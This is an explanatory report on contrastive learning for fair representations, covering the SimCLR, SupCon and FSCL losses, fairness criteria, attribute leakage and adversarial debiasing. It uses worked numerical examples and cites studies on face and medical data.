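# Contrastive learning for fair representations

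## What are contrastive learning and a fair representation?

Contrastive learning trains a neural network by comparing inputs. The network turns each input, such as a photograph of a face, into a vector of numbers called an embedding, or representation. Training moves the embeddings of similar inputs closer together and those of dissimilar inputs further apart. Someone has to decide which inputs count as similar, and that choice largely determines what information the embeddings capture.

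A fair representation is an embedding that keeps the information a task needs and drops information about a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as gender, race or age that should not affect the decision. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, give nearly the same definition and trace the idea to a 2013 paper by Rich Zemel and colleagues. Shen, Han and colleagues (2021) later used contrastive losses to learn fair representations in *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations*, and believed their method was the first to do so.

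### The two-stage recipe

Much of the work on images starts from SimCLR, a method for training on unlabelled photographs that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. It makes two altered copies, or views, of each image in a batch by cropping at random, distorting the colours and blurring. An encoder (in their main experiments ResNet-50, a standard image network) turns each view into an embedding of 2,048 numbers. A much smaller network, the projection head, then compresses the embedding to 128 numbers, which the contrastive loss compares. After training, SimCLR discards the head and keeps only the encoder.

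Two crops of one photograph usually share a similar mix of colours, so a network can match them by colour alone and learn little about what the picture shows. Chen and colleagues suspected this shortcut and added colour distortion to prevent it. An encoder will use any cue that lowers the loss, and in a photograph of a face, gender or age can be such a cue.

In the second stage, the practitioner freezes the encoder's weights and trains a small classifier on top of it to predict the class of interest, called the target label. This stage uses cross-entropy loss, which penalises the classifier for giving the correct class a low probability. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification*, applied this two-stage method to faces with a smaller encoder, ResNet-18. They trained the encoder for 100 passes through the data, then trained a classifier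 with one hidden layer for 10 passes.

Training in two stages matters for fairness because once the encoder is frozen, the classifier can use only the information in the embedding and can't recover anything the first stage left out. Shen and colleagues tried training the encoder and classifier both separately and together. *FairContrast* (Tayebi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues, 2025), which uses tables of personal data instead of images, trains them together on a weighted sum of contrastive loss and cross-entropy.

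### The SimCLR and SupCon losses

With $N$ images in a batch there are $2N$ views. Pick one of them, number $i$, and call it the anchor. Its SimCLR loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{SimCLR}} = -\log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_{j(i)}/\tau)}{\sum_{a \in A(i)} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the vector that the projection head produces for the anchor, and $z_{j(i)}$ is the vector for the other view of the same image, which is the anchor's only positive. The dot is the inner product, which equals the cosine similarity because every vector has length one. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for opposite vectors. $A(i)$ is the set of all views in the batch except the anchor, $\exp$ is the exponential function, and $\tau$ (tau) is the temperature, which divides every similarity.

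The loss is the negative logarithm of the anchor's similarity to its positive, taken as a share of its total similarity to all the other views in the batch. It is near zero when the positive accounts for almost all of that total. The remaining $2N-2$ views are all negatives. Chen and colleagues used batches of up to 8,192 images, which gives each anchor 16,382 negatives.

SimCLR uses no labels. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, put them in, and the result is the SupCon loss:

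$$\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{SupCon}} = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log s_{ip}, \qquad \text{where } s_{ip} = \frac{\exp(z_p \cdot z_i/\tau)}{\sum_{a \in A(i)} \exp(z_a \cdot z_i/\tau)}$$

The share $s_{ip}$ is the SimCLR fraction with view $p$ as the positive. $P(i)$ now contains every view in the batch with the anchor's target label, $|P(i)|$ is the number of such views, and the formula averages the logarithm over all of them. The average is outside the logarithm because accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell from 78.7% to 67.4% when Khosla and colleagues moved it inside. Both losses are summed over all the anchors in a batch.

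A batch of four faces shows the difference. The target label is "smiling", and the batch contains a smiling woman (A), a smiling man (B), an unsmiling woman (C) and an unsmiling man (D). There are two views of each face, so eight in total. The anchor is one view of A, and the similarities are invented for this example.

| Compared with the anchor | Similarity | Under SimCLR | Under SupCon |
|---|---|---|---|
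| Other view of A, smiling woman | 0.8 | positive | positive |
| Two views of B, smiling man | 0.5 each | negative | positive |
| Two views of C, unsmiling woman | 0.6 each | negative | negative |
| Two views of D, unsmiling man | 0.1 each | negative | negative |

So SimCLR has one positive and six negatives, and SupCon has three positives and four negatives. At a temperature of 0.1, the value Park and colleagues use, the other view of A takes 73% of the denominator and the SimCLR loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.32. Each view of B takes less than 4%, which contributes a loss of 3.32, so the SupCon loss is the average of 0.32, 3.32 and 3.32, or 2.32. SupCon training will pull the smiling man towards the smiling woman. SimCLR training will push him away from her, smile or no smile. (The two numbers are not on the same scale, incidentally. With three positives to share the denominator, this anchor's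 SupCon loss can never fall below log 3, about 1.10.)

The temperature controls how much the closest examples dominate. Each negative contributes to the gradient in proportion to its share of the denominator. A view of C therefore weighs about 150 times as much as a view of D at a temperature of 0.1, but only 1.6 times as much at a temperature of 1. Khosla and colleagues regard this automatic emphasis on hard examples as a strength of the loss, since older methods had to search for them explicitly.

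Neither formula includes a sensitive attribute such as gender, but SupCon embeddings still encode one when it is correlated with the target label in the training data.

### When is a decision fair?

The literature uses the term "group" loosely. This report follows Park and colleagues in using it to mean all the examples that share both a target label and a value of the sensitive attribute, such as smiling women. A sensitive group is all the examples that share a value of the sensitive attribute, such as all women.

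The standard fairness criteria compare rates across sensitive groups. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true target label is positive. Its true positive rate is the share of those members whom the classifier labels positive, and its false positive rate is the share of its truly negative members whom the classifier labels positive. The prediction is $\hat{Y}$, the true label is $Y$ and the sensitive attribute is $S$, each 0 or 1.

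Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=1)$$

Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed as a better criterion, compares only people with the same true label:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=0, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=1, Y=y) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

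Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates ($y=1$) and equal false positive rates ($y=0$) across sensitive groups. Equal opportunity is weaker and requires only the first. If a positive label means that someone would repay a loan, equal opportunity requires that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan in every sensitive group, but it sets no requirement for people who would default.

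Suppose a classifier has these rates:

| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Positive prediction rate | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.26 |

The last row follows from the others. Among women, 60% are truly positive and 40% negative. The classifier accepts 90% of the positives and 30% of the negatives, so it accepts 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66 of women overall. For men, the same calculation gives 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40. The demographic parity gap is 0.26, the equal opportunity gap is 0.20, and the equalized odds gap is 0.15 if we average the two error-rate gaps.

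Only part of that 0.26 parity gap comes from treating equal cases unequally. If men had the same true and false positive rates as women, equalized odds would hold exactly and men's positive prediction rate would rise to 0.54. A parity gap of 0.12 would remain, entirely because the base rates differ. A classifier that made no errors would have a parity gap of 0.20.

Hardt and colleagues' main complaint against demographic parity is that it can rule out the perfect predictor. They add that it can allow a bad one, since a lender could accept qualified applicants from one sensitive group and unqualified applicants from the other and still match the percentages. Their objection assumes that the true labels can be trusted. If past discrimination has shaped the labels, a classifier that predicts them perfectly reproduces the discrimination and still satisfies equalized odds. Chouldechova and Roth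 give the example of arrest records used to measure crime when police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others.

They also point out two limits that all these criteria share. The criteria guarantee fairness only for sensitive groups on average, not for any individual. And except in trivial cases, no classifier can equalize false positive rates, false negative rates and the reliability of its positive predictions across groups at once, so someone has to choose which to equalize.

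### Why equalized odds scores from different papers do not compare

Papers compute the equalized odds gap in different ways. Park and colleagues average the two gaps, which gives 0.15 for the classifier above. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, add the gap in false positive rates to the gap in false negative rates, which gives 0.30. Shen and colleagues compute the true positive rate gap for each target label and take the root mean square of these gaps. With two labels, this uses the same two gaps and gives 0.16.

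The classifier is the same in all three cases, so a reader who compared a 0.15 from one paper with a 0.30 from another would wrongly conclude that one method had halved the unfairness. Some papers also multiply by 100, so that 0.15 becomes 15. The figures can still be compared within a single paper, where every method is scored with the same formula. *SHaSaM* (Majee and Iyer, 2026), for example, reports an improvement of up to 2.7 points in equalized odds on two collections of face photographs, but this applies only to the methods compared in that paper.

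### Leakage and mutual information

The criteria so far concern decisions. Embeddings are usually tested for leakage, which is how accurately a separate classifier can recover the sensitive attribute from them. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) described the procedure in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. After training the encoder, they compute its embeddings and train a new classifier, which they call the attacker, to predict the attribute from the embeddings alone. If the attacker does better than chance on examples it has not seen, the attribute has leaked.

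An encoder has usually learned the protected attribute. Elazar and Goldberg trained one to judge the sentiment of tweets, using data in which sentiment and the author's race, which they inferred from dialect, were perfectly balanced. An attacker still recovered race from the encoder's representations 64.5% of the time, where chance was 50%. When the researchers skewed the data so that race and sentiment were correlated, the attacker's accuracy rose to 73.5%.

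Shen and colleagues measure leakage at two points, in the embedding and in the classifier's output scores. The distinction matters because correct predictions can themselves leak an attribute. In the example above, with as many women as men, someone who guesses "woman" for every truly positive case is correct 60% of the time without using a classifier. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) measured this effect on two image collections, COCO and imSitu, where the correct labels alone revealed a person's gender about 68% of the time. When the correct labels reveal an attribute in this way, predictions can have zero leakage only if some of them are wrong.

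The theoretical counterpart of leakage is the mutual information $I(Z;S)$, which measures how much knowing the embedding $Z$ reduces uncertainty about the sensitive attribute $S$. It is zero exactly when $Z$ and $S$ are statistically independent, and then no attacker can predict $S$ from $Z$ better than chance.

Leakage is only a proxy for how much information about a protected attribute remains in a representation. A weak attacker's failure to recover the attribute is little evidence that it is absent, because a stronger attacker may succeed. Shen and colleagues used a linear attacker, which misses any information that takes a curved boundary to find.

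### Why make the embedding fair?

If only the decisions need to be fair, one can train a fair classifier without making the embedding fair, as many methods do. *Learning Fair and Transferable Representations* (2019) notes that these methods learn one fair model from the raw data for a single task or a fixed set of tasks, whereas a fair representation is a property of the encoder, regardless of which model is trained on top of it.

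The argument for making the encoder fair is that its embeddings can be reused. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, observed that a fair embedding can serve several tasks, and that it lets one party take responsibility for fairness while another concentrates on prediction. Madras and colleagues designed their method for this situation, with a data owner who sells embeddings to a company that makes predictions. The owner cannot control what the company does with the embeddings. The company may care only about accuracy, or may actively want to discriminate, so the owner wants an embedding that is safe in either case.

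Such a guarantee exists for demographic parity, and the worked example shows why. Guessing "woman" for every yes and "man" for every no is correct for 66% of the women and 60% of the men, or 63% overall when there are equally many of each. Any classifier with a parity gap can be used in this way as a detector of the sensitive attribute, with an accuracy of 50% plus half the gap. So if no possible detector working from the embedding can exceed 55% accuracy, no classifier built on that embedding can have a parity gap above 0.10, even one designed to discriminate. Madras and colleagues prove the general version, as well as one for equalized odds in which the detector must also be given the true label.

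It is hard to ensure that no possible detector can recover the attribute. Chouldechova and Roth warn that a buyer with a more powerful model than the owner's may recover information the owner believed was gone. Hiding the attribute may also not be enough for fair decisions, since parity can hold while error rates still differ between groups.

### Adversarial training, the older approach

Before contrastive losses, the usual way to get a fair embedding was adversarial training, and Edwards and Storkey's paper is an early example. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict the sensitive attribute from the embedding, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail and the target label easy to predict. In simplified form:

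$$\min_{\text{encoder, classifier}} \; \max_{\text{adversary}} \; L_{\text{task}} - \lambda L_{\text{adversary}}$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the classifier's error on the target label, $L_{\text{adversary}}$ is the adversary's error on the sensitive attribute, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the adversary's error. Many implementations use gradient reversal, in which a layer between the encoder and the adversary passes the embedding forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient coming back by $-\lambda$. The encoder is then updated in the direction that increases the adversary's error.

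Adversarial training works up to a point. Elazar and Goldberg's adversary ended up predicting race with 49.0% accuracy, no better than chance, but a new attacker with the same architecture, trained on the finished embeddings, reached 56.0%. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%. Using larger adversaries or several at once reduced the leak but did not eliminate it. *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations* (2020) offers the explanation that the encoder can learn to evade one particular adversary instead of discarding the information, and that the two networks can keep adapting to each other without converging, however large the adversary is.

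The adversary and the encoder are also hard to balance. Edwards and Storkey found that an adversary that is too good leaves the encoder with hardly any training signal, and one that is too poor gives it a useless signal. Adversaries can also slow training. On a tweet sentiment task in 2021, Shen and colleagues found that a method with three adversaries took 6.5 times as long to train as an ordinary classifier, while their own contrastive method took 1.5 times as long.

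Researchers still use adversarial training despite these problems. *FairEnc* (2026), a model for detecting glaucoma, trains its image encoder against a network that predicts several sensitive attributes at once. But the problems do make a method without an adversary appealing. A contrastive loss already needs a rule for choosing positives and negatives, and that rule can take the sensitive attribute into account. Majee and Iyer choose positives that have the anchor's target label but a different sensitive attribute value, and negatives that have a different target label but the same sensitive attribute value. If the anchor is the smiling woman in the batch of four, the smiling man is the positive, the unsmiling woman is the negative, and the unsmiling man is not used.

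## Why does ordinary contrastive learning pick up gender, race or age?

SupCon training pulls together examples with the same target label, and anything else those examples tend to share makes this easier. Suppose most of the people labelled "attractive" in a set of photographs are women, and most of those labelled "unattractive" are men. An encoder can then bring the faces labelled "attractive" closer together partly by encoding gender. The loss falls whether the encoder uses gender or the features the label is meant to describe.

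Park and colleagues described this shortcut in 2022 and also pointed to unequal group sizes. A large group supplies more anchors and positives than a small one, so training does more to give it a tight, well-separated cluster.

### How encoding gender lowers the loss

In an example with invented numbers, a batch has ten people for each target label. Eight women and two men are labelled attractive, and two women and eight men are labelled unattractive. Every positive starts at a similarity of 0.6 to its anchor and every negative at 0.5, and the temperature is 0.1. At first, the similarities depend slightly on the target label and not at all on gender.

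If the encoder now begins to encode gender, every similarity between two people of the same gender rises by a small step, and every similarity between a man and a woman falls by the same step. We measure the step in units of the temperature, so a step of 1 changes the similarity by 0.1.

Suppose the anchor is an attractive woman. Eight of her ten positives are women and move closer, while two are men and move away, so her average similarity to her positives rises by 0.6 per unit of step. This alone would lower her loss by 0.6, but the denominator of the loss also grows. Positives make up 73% of the denominator, and their similarity to her rises by 0.6 on average. Negatives make up the other 27%, and their similarity falls by 0.6 because eight in ten of them are men. The logarithm of the denominator therefore rises by 0.73 × 0.6 − 0.27 × 0.6 = 0.28, and her loss changes by −0.6 + 0.28 = −0.32.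 For an attractive man, every sign is reversed, so his loss rises by 0.32.

| Anchor | Share of anchors | Positives of the anchor's gender | Negatives of the anchor's gender | Change in loss per unit of step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive woman or unattractive man | 80% | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | −0.32 |
| Attractive man or unattractive woman | 20% | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | +0.32 |
| All anchors | 100% | | | −0.19 |

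Encoding gender lowers the loss overall because the anchors that gain outnumber those that lose by four to one. (The counts ignore the fact that an anchor isn't its own positive. Counting exactly, with two views of each face, gives −0.33, +0.36 and again −0.19.)

A classifier is more likely to mislabel an anchor that has moved towards examples of the other class. The attractive man has moved towards the unattractive men and away from the attractive women, so the classifier is more likely to label him unattractive. It is also more likely to label the unattractive woman attractive. The first error lowers the true positive rate for men and the second raises the false positive rate for women, and both widen the equalized odds gap.

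This first-order calculation holds only for small steps. If nothing else in the batch changed, the loss would stop falling at a step of about 0.2, which changes the similarity by only 0.02.

The same algebra works for other batches. Let $q$ be the negatives' share of the denominator, and let $f_P$ and $f_N$ be the shares of an anchor's positives and negatives that have its gender. Per unit of step, the anchor's loss changes by

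$$-2q\,(f_P - f_N)$$

If the two target labels are equally common, the average over the batch is $-2qd^2$, where $d$ is the difference in the share of women between the two labels (0.6 above). Because $d$ is squared, any correlation between gender and the label, positive or negative, gives some incentive to encode gender. With no correlation, the first-order incentive is zero.

The incentive also depends on how well the encoder already separates the labels. An encoder that can't yet tell them apart has $q = 0.5$, and the average change is −0.36. If positives had a similarity of 0.9 and negatives were still at 0.5, $q$ would be about 0.02 and the incentive would almost vanish. So gender should be most useful as a shortcut when the target label is hard to learn from anything else, which is plausibly true of a vague label like attractiveness.

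### What Theorem 1 proves

Park and colleagues' Theorem 1 makes the general claim. It compares two moments in training and concludes that the SupCon loss is lower at whichever moment has the higher mutual information between the representation and the sensitive attribute. The theorem applies to what they call an ideally biased dataset, which meets these conditions:

- There are as many values of the sensitive attribute as there are target labels. Call this number $m$. Every label has the same number of examples, and so does every value.
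- Each target label is tied to one sensitive value, and no two labels are tied to the same one.
- Within a label, the tied value has $r$ times as many examples as each of the others, and $r$ is at least $m^2$.

The proof also assumes that as mutual information rises, examples with the same sensitive value become more similar and those with different values become less similar, by about the same amount on average. The denominator of the loss then doesn't grow, because at most half the batch has the anchor's sensitive value. The numerator grows because, among pairs of examples with the same target label, those with the same sensitive value outnumber the mixed ones. The batch above is the case $m = 2$, $r = 4$. Each label has 8² + 2² = 68 same-gender pairs and 2 × 8 × 2 = 32 mixed ones, counting each pair once in each direction and including self-pairs.

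The condition on $r$ is stricter than necessary. With two labels, the surplus of same-gender pairs is proportional to $(r-1)^2$, so any ratio above 1 is enough. With three labels, the pair counts require a ratio above 4, but the theorem requires 9.

More seriously, the proof assumes that, before the change, examples with the anchor's sensitive value are on average about as similar to the anchor as other examples are. In biased data, this is false once the encoder has learned something about the target label, because most examples that share a majority anchor's gender are also its positives, which the encoder already represents as more similar to it. For the worked batch, the proof's approximation gives an average change of −0.36, which is the value for an encoder that has learned nothing about the label, while the direct calculation gives −0.19.

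Real data rarely meet the conditions. Most of Park and colleagues' experiments use CelebA, which has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no labels each. According to their supplement, the training set has 64,589 attractive women and 19,014 attractive men, a ratio of 3.4. It has 49,247 unattractive men and 29,920 unattractive women, a ratio of 1.65. The theorem requires a ratio of 4 in both cases. When age is the sensitive attribute, the one-to-one condition also fails, because young people are the majority in both the attractive and unattractive groups.

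The theorem describes an idealised case, but the incentive doesn't depend on its conditions. With CelebA's real counts and the similarities assumed above, encoding gender lowers the loss by about 0.08 per unit of step, and encoding age lowers it by about 0.05. The loss falls in both cases, as the theorem predicts, but the incentive is less than half as strong as in the 8:2 batch.

The researchers also built training sets from UTK Face, another collection of face photographs. In these sets, men outnumber women by two, three or four to one in one sensitive group, and women outnumber men by the same ratio in the other. The 4:1 version does meet the theorem's conditions on the data. Fairness worsened as the ratio rose, as we would expect if the correlation between gender and sensitive group causes the unfairness.

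*Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Barbano, Dufumier and Tartaglione, 2022) also explains why SupCon and related self-supervised methods can fail on biased data. The argument starts from the margin by which an anchor's positives should be closer to the anchor than its negatives are.

### How larger groups get more weight

The SupCon loss divides each anchor's total by its number of positives, so an anchor with many positives counts no more than one with few. But it doesn't correct for how many anchors each group has, or for how many of an anchor's positives come from each group. Park and colleagues show this by rewriting the loss as a sum over groups.

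In the 8:2 batch, attractive women supply 80% of the attractive anchors and 80% of those anchors' positives. So 64% of the weight goes to pulling attractive women towards each other, 32% to pulling attractive women and men together, and 4% to pulling attractive men towards each other. Attractive women outnumber attractive men four to one, but the pull among the women gets sixteen times the weight of the pull among the men. For attractive people in CelebA, the same calculation gives a factor of about 11.5.

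Park and colleagues argue that this makes majority groups' clusters more compact and more widely separated from the opposite target label. They rely on earlier work on imbalanced data for the last step of the argument, that uneven clusters lead to uneven accuracy.

Their plots of SupCon embeddings fit this account. The faces form four clusters, one for each combination of attractiveness and gender, and the two minority groups are closer to faces with the opposite attractiveness label than the two majority groups are. The plots are two-dimensional projections of only 50 faces per group, so they are suggestive at best. Removing the causes one at a time gives better evidence. The equalized odds gap for attractiveness and gender fell from 30.5 to 11.5 with a loss that blocks the shortcut, and to 6.5 when the researchers also corrected for group size.

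### Why removing the labels does not remove the problem

SimCLR uses no target labels, so a correlation between gender and a label can't affect its loss. It picks up gender for a different reason. An anchor's only positive is another view of the same photograph, which always shows a person of the same gender, so $f_P$ is 1. If half of the negatives have that gender, $f_N$ is 0.5 and the formula above gives a change of $-q$ for every anchor. Gender helps to find the matching view among the others even when the data are perfectly balanced. (So does any other stable feature of a face, such as its shape.)

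The embeddings disadvantage a group only when someone trains a classifier on them with labels that are correlated with gender, because the classifier can then use gender to predict the labels. Park and colleagues measured the equalized odds gap on CelebA, with attractiveness as the label and gender as the sensitive attribute. It was 29.4 for SimCLR, which learns embeddings without labels, and 30.5 for SupCon, which uses them, so leaving the labels out hardly reduced the gap.

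Other studies have found sensitive attributes in models trained without labels. Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo (2022), in *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning*, applied a psychological test of social bias to a range of image models trained on ImageNet and found that the number of biases varied with the type of training. *Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation* (2025) examined a model trained without labels on Adult, a table of personal data. Gender and family relationship had far more influence on that model than education or occupation.

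### Is SupCon less fair than cross-entropy?

Cross-entropy training can exploit the same correlation, since gender also helps to predict the label directly, so none of this shows that contrastive learning is worse. Park and colleagues compared the two losses in nine CelebA settings, with the same encoder architecture and three runs each. The figures are equalized odds gaps in percentage points.

| Target label | Sensitive attribute | Cross-entropy | SupCon |
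|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | Gender | 27.8 | 30.5 |
| Attractive | Age | 16.8 | 21.7 |
| Big nose | Gender | 17.6 | 20.7 |
| Big nose | Age | 14.7 | 16.9 |
| Bags under eyes | Gender | 15.0 | 20.8 |
| Bags under eyes | Age | 12.7 | 10.8 |
| Attractive and mouth slightly open | Gender | 30.0 | 22.8 |
| Big nose and bags under eyes | Gender | 12.9 | 12.5 |
| Attractive | Gender and age | 31.3 | 24.4 |

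SupCon had a larger gap than cross-entropy in five settings and a smaller one in four, though the difference between 12.9 and 12.5 is within the variation between runs. The average gap was 19.9 for cross-entropy and 20.1 for SupCon. SupCon did worse in five of the six settings with a single target label and a single attribute, and better in all three that combined several labels or attributes. These results support the claim that SupCon embeddings are unfair on biased data, but not the stronger claim that SupCon is generally less fair than cross-entropy.

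*Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning* (Nicollier, Pic et al., 2026) makes a similar comparison with newer self-supervised methods that have no negatives. These methods match the views of each image and spread the embeddings as a whole over a fixed distribution, such as the surface of a sphere. On attractiveness and gender in CelebA, cross-entropy had an equalized odds gap of 21.4, while three self-supervised methods without any fairness correction were less accurate and had gaps between 31.4 and 50.4. For big noses the difference was much smaller, with a gap of 24.6 for cross-entropy and 24.7 to 28.3 for the others. Self-supervised embeddings can evidently be unfair even when training doesn't push negatives away.

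Theorem 1 concerns the projection head's vectors, but the classifier uses the encoder's embedding. In one experiment, Nicollier and colleagues trained an encoder from scratch with a loss designed to make the head's vectors independent of gender. The gap measured on the encoder's embedding rose from 3.2 after 49 passes through the data to 31.7 after 200, while accuracy rose from 72.0% to 75.8%. The researchers suggest that the mismatch between head and encoder may be responsible. If so, the amount of gender information in the head's vectors is an unreliable guide to how much is in the embedding.

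### Can self-supervised training make a model fairer?

Self-supervised learning should arguably make models fairer, because human labels can carry prejudice and a self-supervised encoder does most of its learning before any labels are used. *Using Self-supervised Learning Can Improve Model Fairness* (Yfantidou, Spathis and colleagues, 2024) tested this on three collections of health and behavioural data. MIMIC contains hospital records for predicting deaths in intensive care, MESA has wrist-sensor readings for telling sleep from waking, and GLOBEM has phone and activity data for detecting depression.

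They trained a version of SimCLR adapted to time series, making each view by rescaling or inverting the signal. They then fine-tuned the network on labels with different layers frozen, and compared it with a similar network trained on labels from the start. Their fairness measure, parity deviation, is how far the ratio of two sensitive groups' rates is from 1, where the rate is of positive predictions or of one of four kinds of error. Zero means parity, and they treat anything below 0.2 as acceptable. The last two columns give the AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

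| Data | Parity deviation, supervised | Parity deviation, self-supervised | AUROC, supervised | AUROC, self-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.839 | 0.829 |
| MESA | no significant difference | no significant difference | 0.830 | 0.811 |
| GLOBEM | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.534 | 0.524 |

The paper's headline improvement in fairness, of up to 30%, comes from GLOBEM. But both models were close to guessing on that dataset, and the confidence intervals for their AUROC scores include 0.5. A model that guesses at random treats every sensitive group alike, so a gain in fairness at that level means little. The MIMIC result is more credible but smaller. The AUROC for Black patients was 0.077 below the overall figure with supervised training and still 0.070 below it with self-supervised training.

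The gains also depended on how the researchers fine-tuned the encoder. On MIMIC and GLOBEM, parity deviation was lowest when they retrained some of its layers and froze the rest, whereas the two-stage recipe freezes all of them.

Later studies have not confirmed a general advantage. In *FairSSL*, Cheong, Mogharabin and colleagues (2025) compared supervised and self-supervised models that combine several kinds of data. They measured equalized odds between men and women as a ratio, with 1 meaning equal. On D-Vlog, a set of 961 video diaries for detecting depression, seven supervised models scored between 0.71 and 1.62, and five contrastive ones between 1.64 and 4.49. On MODMA, which has brain recordings and speech from only 53 people, three of the five supervised models scored 0, and the other two scored 0.86 and 1.43. The four contrastive models scored 0, 2.00, 2.50 and 4.00, so neither kind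 was reliably fair. They conclude that self-supervised training doesn't necessarily improve fairness.

The most closely controlled comparison so far uses chest X-rays. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) trained encoders on the same hospital's images with three objectives: a SimCLR-style loss, ordinary supervised training on 13 findings, and a contrastive loss that matches each X-ray to its written report. They froze each encoder and fitted one simple classifier per finding. Racial gaps in the false positive rate appeared in 74 of 78 models with the SimCLR-style loss, 73 of 78 with supervised training and 125 of 130 with report matching.

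The objective did affect the size of those gaps. Where report matching differed significantly from one of the other two, its gap was smaller in 51 of 54 cases, so a contrastive loss can also produce the smaller gap. Training on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial category had no consistent effect. The gap changed significantly in 15 of 78 comparisons, rising in seven and falling in eight. Equal numbers overall don't remove a correlation between race and a finding, and in the SupCon calculation that correlation creates the incentive.

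Lotfinia and colleagues also tested an untrained encoder with random weights. Its classifiers showed the same pattern of racial gaps in false positive rates, so such gaps can appear even when the encoder has learned nothing about race.

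## How does FSCL control similarity between groups, and how well does it work?

SupCon training favours an encoder that learns gender, because gender helps tell an anchor's positives from its negatives. Park and colleagues designed the Fair Supervised Contrastive Loss (FSCL) in 2022 to remove that advantage. FSCL keeps SupCon's positives but compares each anchor only with negatives that share its sensitive attribute value. A smiling woman's negatives are then all unsmiling women, so knowing that someone is a woman no longer helps pick out the positives.

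### The four similarities

Another example can share the anchor's target label, its sensitive attribute value, both or neither. This gives four similarities, shown here for a smiling woman as the anchor:

| Compared with | Target label | Gender | Name in the paper | SupCon | FSCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling women | same | same | intra-group | raises it | raises it |
| Smiling men | same | different | sensitive inter-group | raises it | raises it |
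| Unsmiling women | different | same | target inter-group | lowers it | lowers it |
| Unsmiling men | different | different | target and sensitive inter-group | lowers it | no direct effect |

The two losses differ in direction only in the last row. FSCL has no term that compares the smiling woman with an unsmiling man. If training works, he still ends up far from her, because the loss pulls him towards unsmiling women and away from smiling men, while it pulls her towards smiling men and away from unsmiling women.

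### The FSCL formula

In the notation used for SupCon, the loss for anchor $i$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{FSCL}} = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log t_{ip}, \qquad \text{where } t_{ip} = \frac{\exp(z_p \cdot z_i/\tau)}{\sum_{k \in K(i)} \exp(z_k \cdot z_i/\tau)}$$

$P(i)$ still contains every view with the anchor's target label, whatever its sensitive attribute. $K(i)$ contains only the views that have a different target label from the anchor but the same sensitive attribute value. SupCon's denominator sums over every other view in the batch, while FSCL's leaves out the negatives of the other gender and all the positives.

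With the positives gone from the denominator, the formula simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{FSCL}} = \log \sum_{k \in K(i)} \exp(z_i \cdot z_k/\tau) \; - \; \frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \frac{z_i \cdot z_p}{\tau}$$

So the loss measures the anchor's similarity to its same-gender negatives minus its average similarity to its positives. In the batch of four faces, the anchor's positives have similarities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.6, and its same-gender negatives, the two views of the unsmiling woman, each have a similarity of 0.6. At a temperature of 0.1, the loss is therefore 6 + log 2 − 6, or about 0.69. The fraction inside the logarithm is no longer a share of a total, so it can exceed 1 and the loss can be negative.

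The simpler form also shows that FSCL pulls on every positive equally hard, however close it already is. SupCon pulls less on a positive as its share of the denominator grows, and pushes it away once that share exceeds an equal split among the positives. In the same batch, the other view of the smiling woman takes 73% of SupCon's denominator, and an equal split among three positives would be 33%, so SupCon pushes it slightly away.

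### Why encoding gender stops paying

Suppose the encoder starts to encode gender, so that the representations of same-gender faces become more similar and those of different-gender faces become less similar. The effect on the loss depends on the positive sample.

If the positive has the anchor's gender, the positive and all the negatives move closer to the anchor together. The numerator and the denominator grow by the same factor, so the fraction doesn't change, and gender doesn't help distinguish the positive from the negatives.

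If the positive and the anchor have different genders, encoding gender moves the positive away from the anchor and all the negatives closer to it. The numerator shrinks and the denominator grows, so the loss rises.

In the earlier 8:2 batch, we again measure the step in units of the temperature. For an attractive woman, the terms for the eight positives of her own gender don't change. The term for each of the two men rises by 2, one unit because he moved away and one because her negatives moved closer. Averaged over her ten positives, her loss rises by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. An attractive man has eight positives of the other gender out of ten, so his loss rises by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Four in five anchors belong to a majority group, so the average rise is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.64.

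| Anchor | Change in SupCon loss | Change in FSCL loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive woman or unattractive man | −0.32 | +0.40 |
| Attractive man or unattractive woman | +0.32 | +1.60 |
| All anchors | −0.19 | +0.64 |

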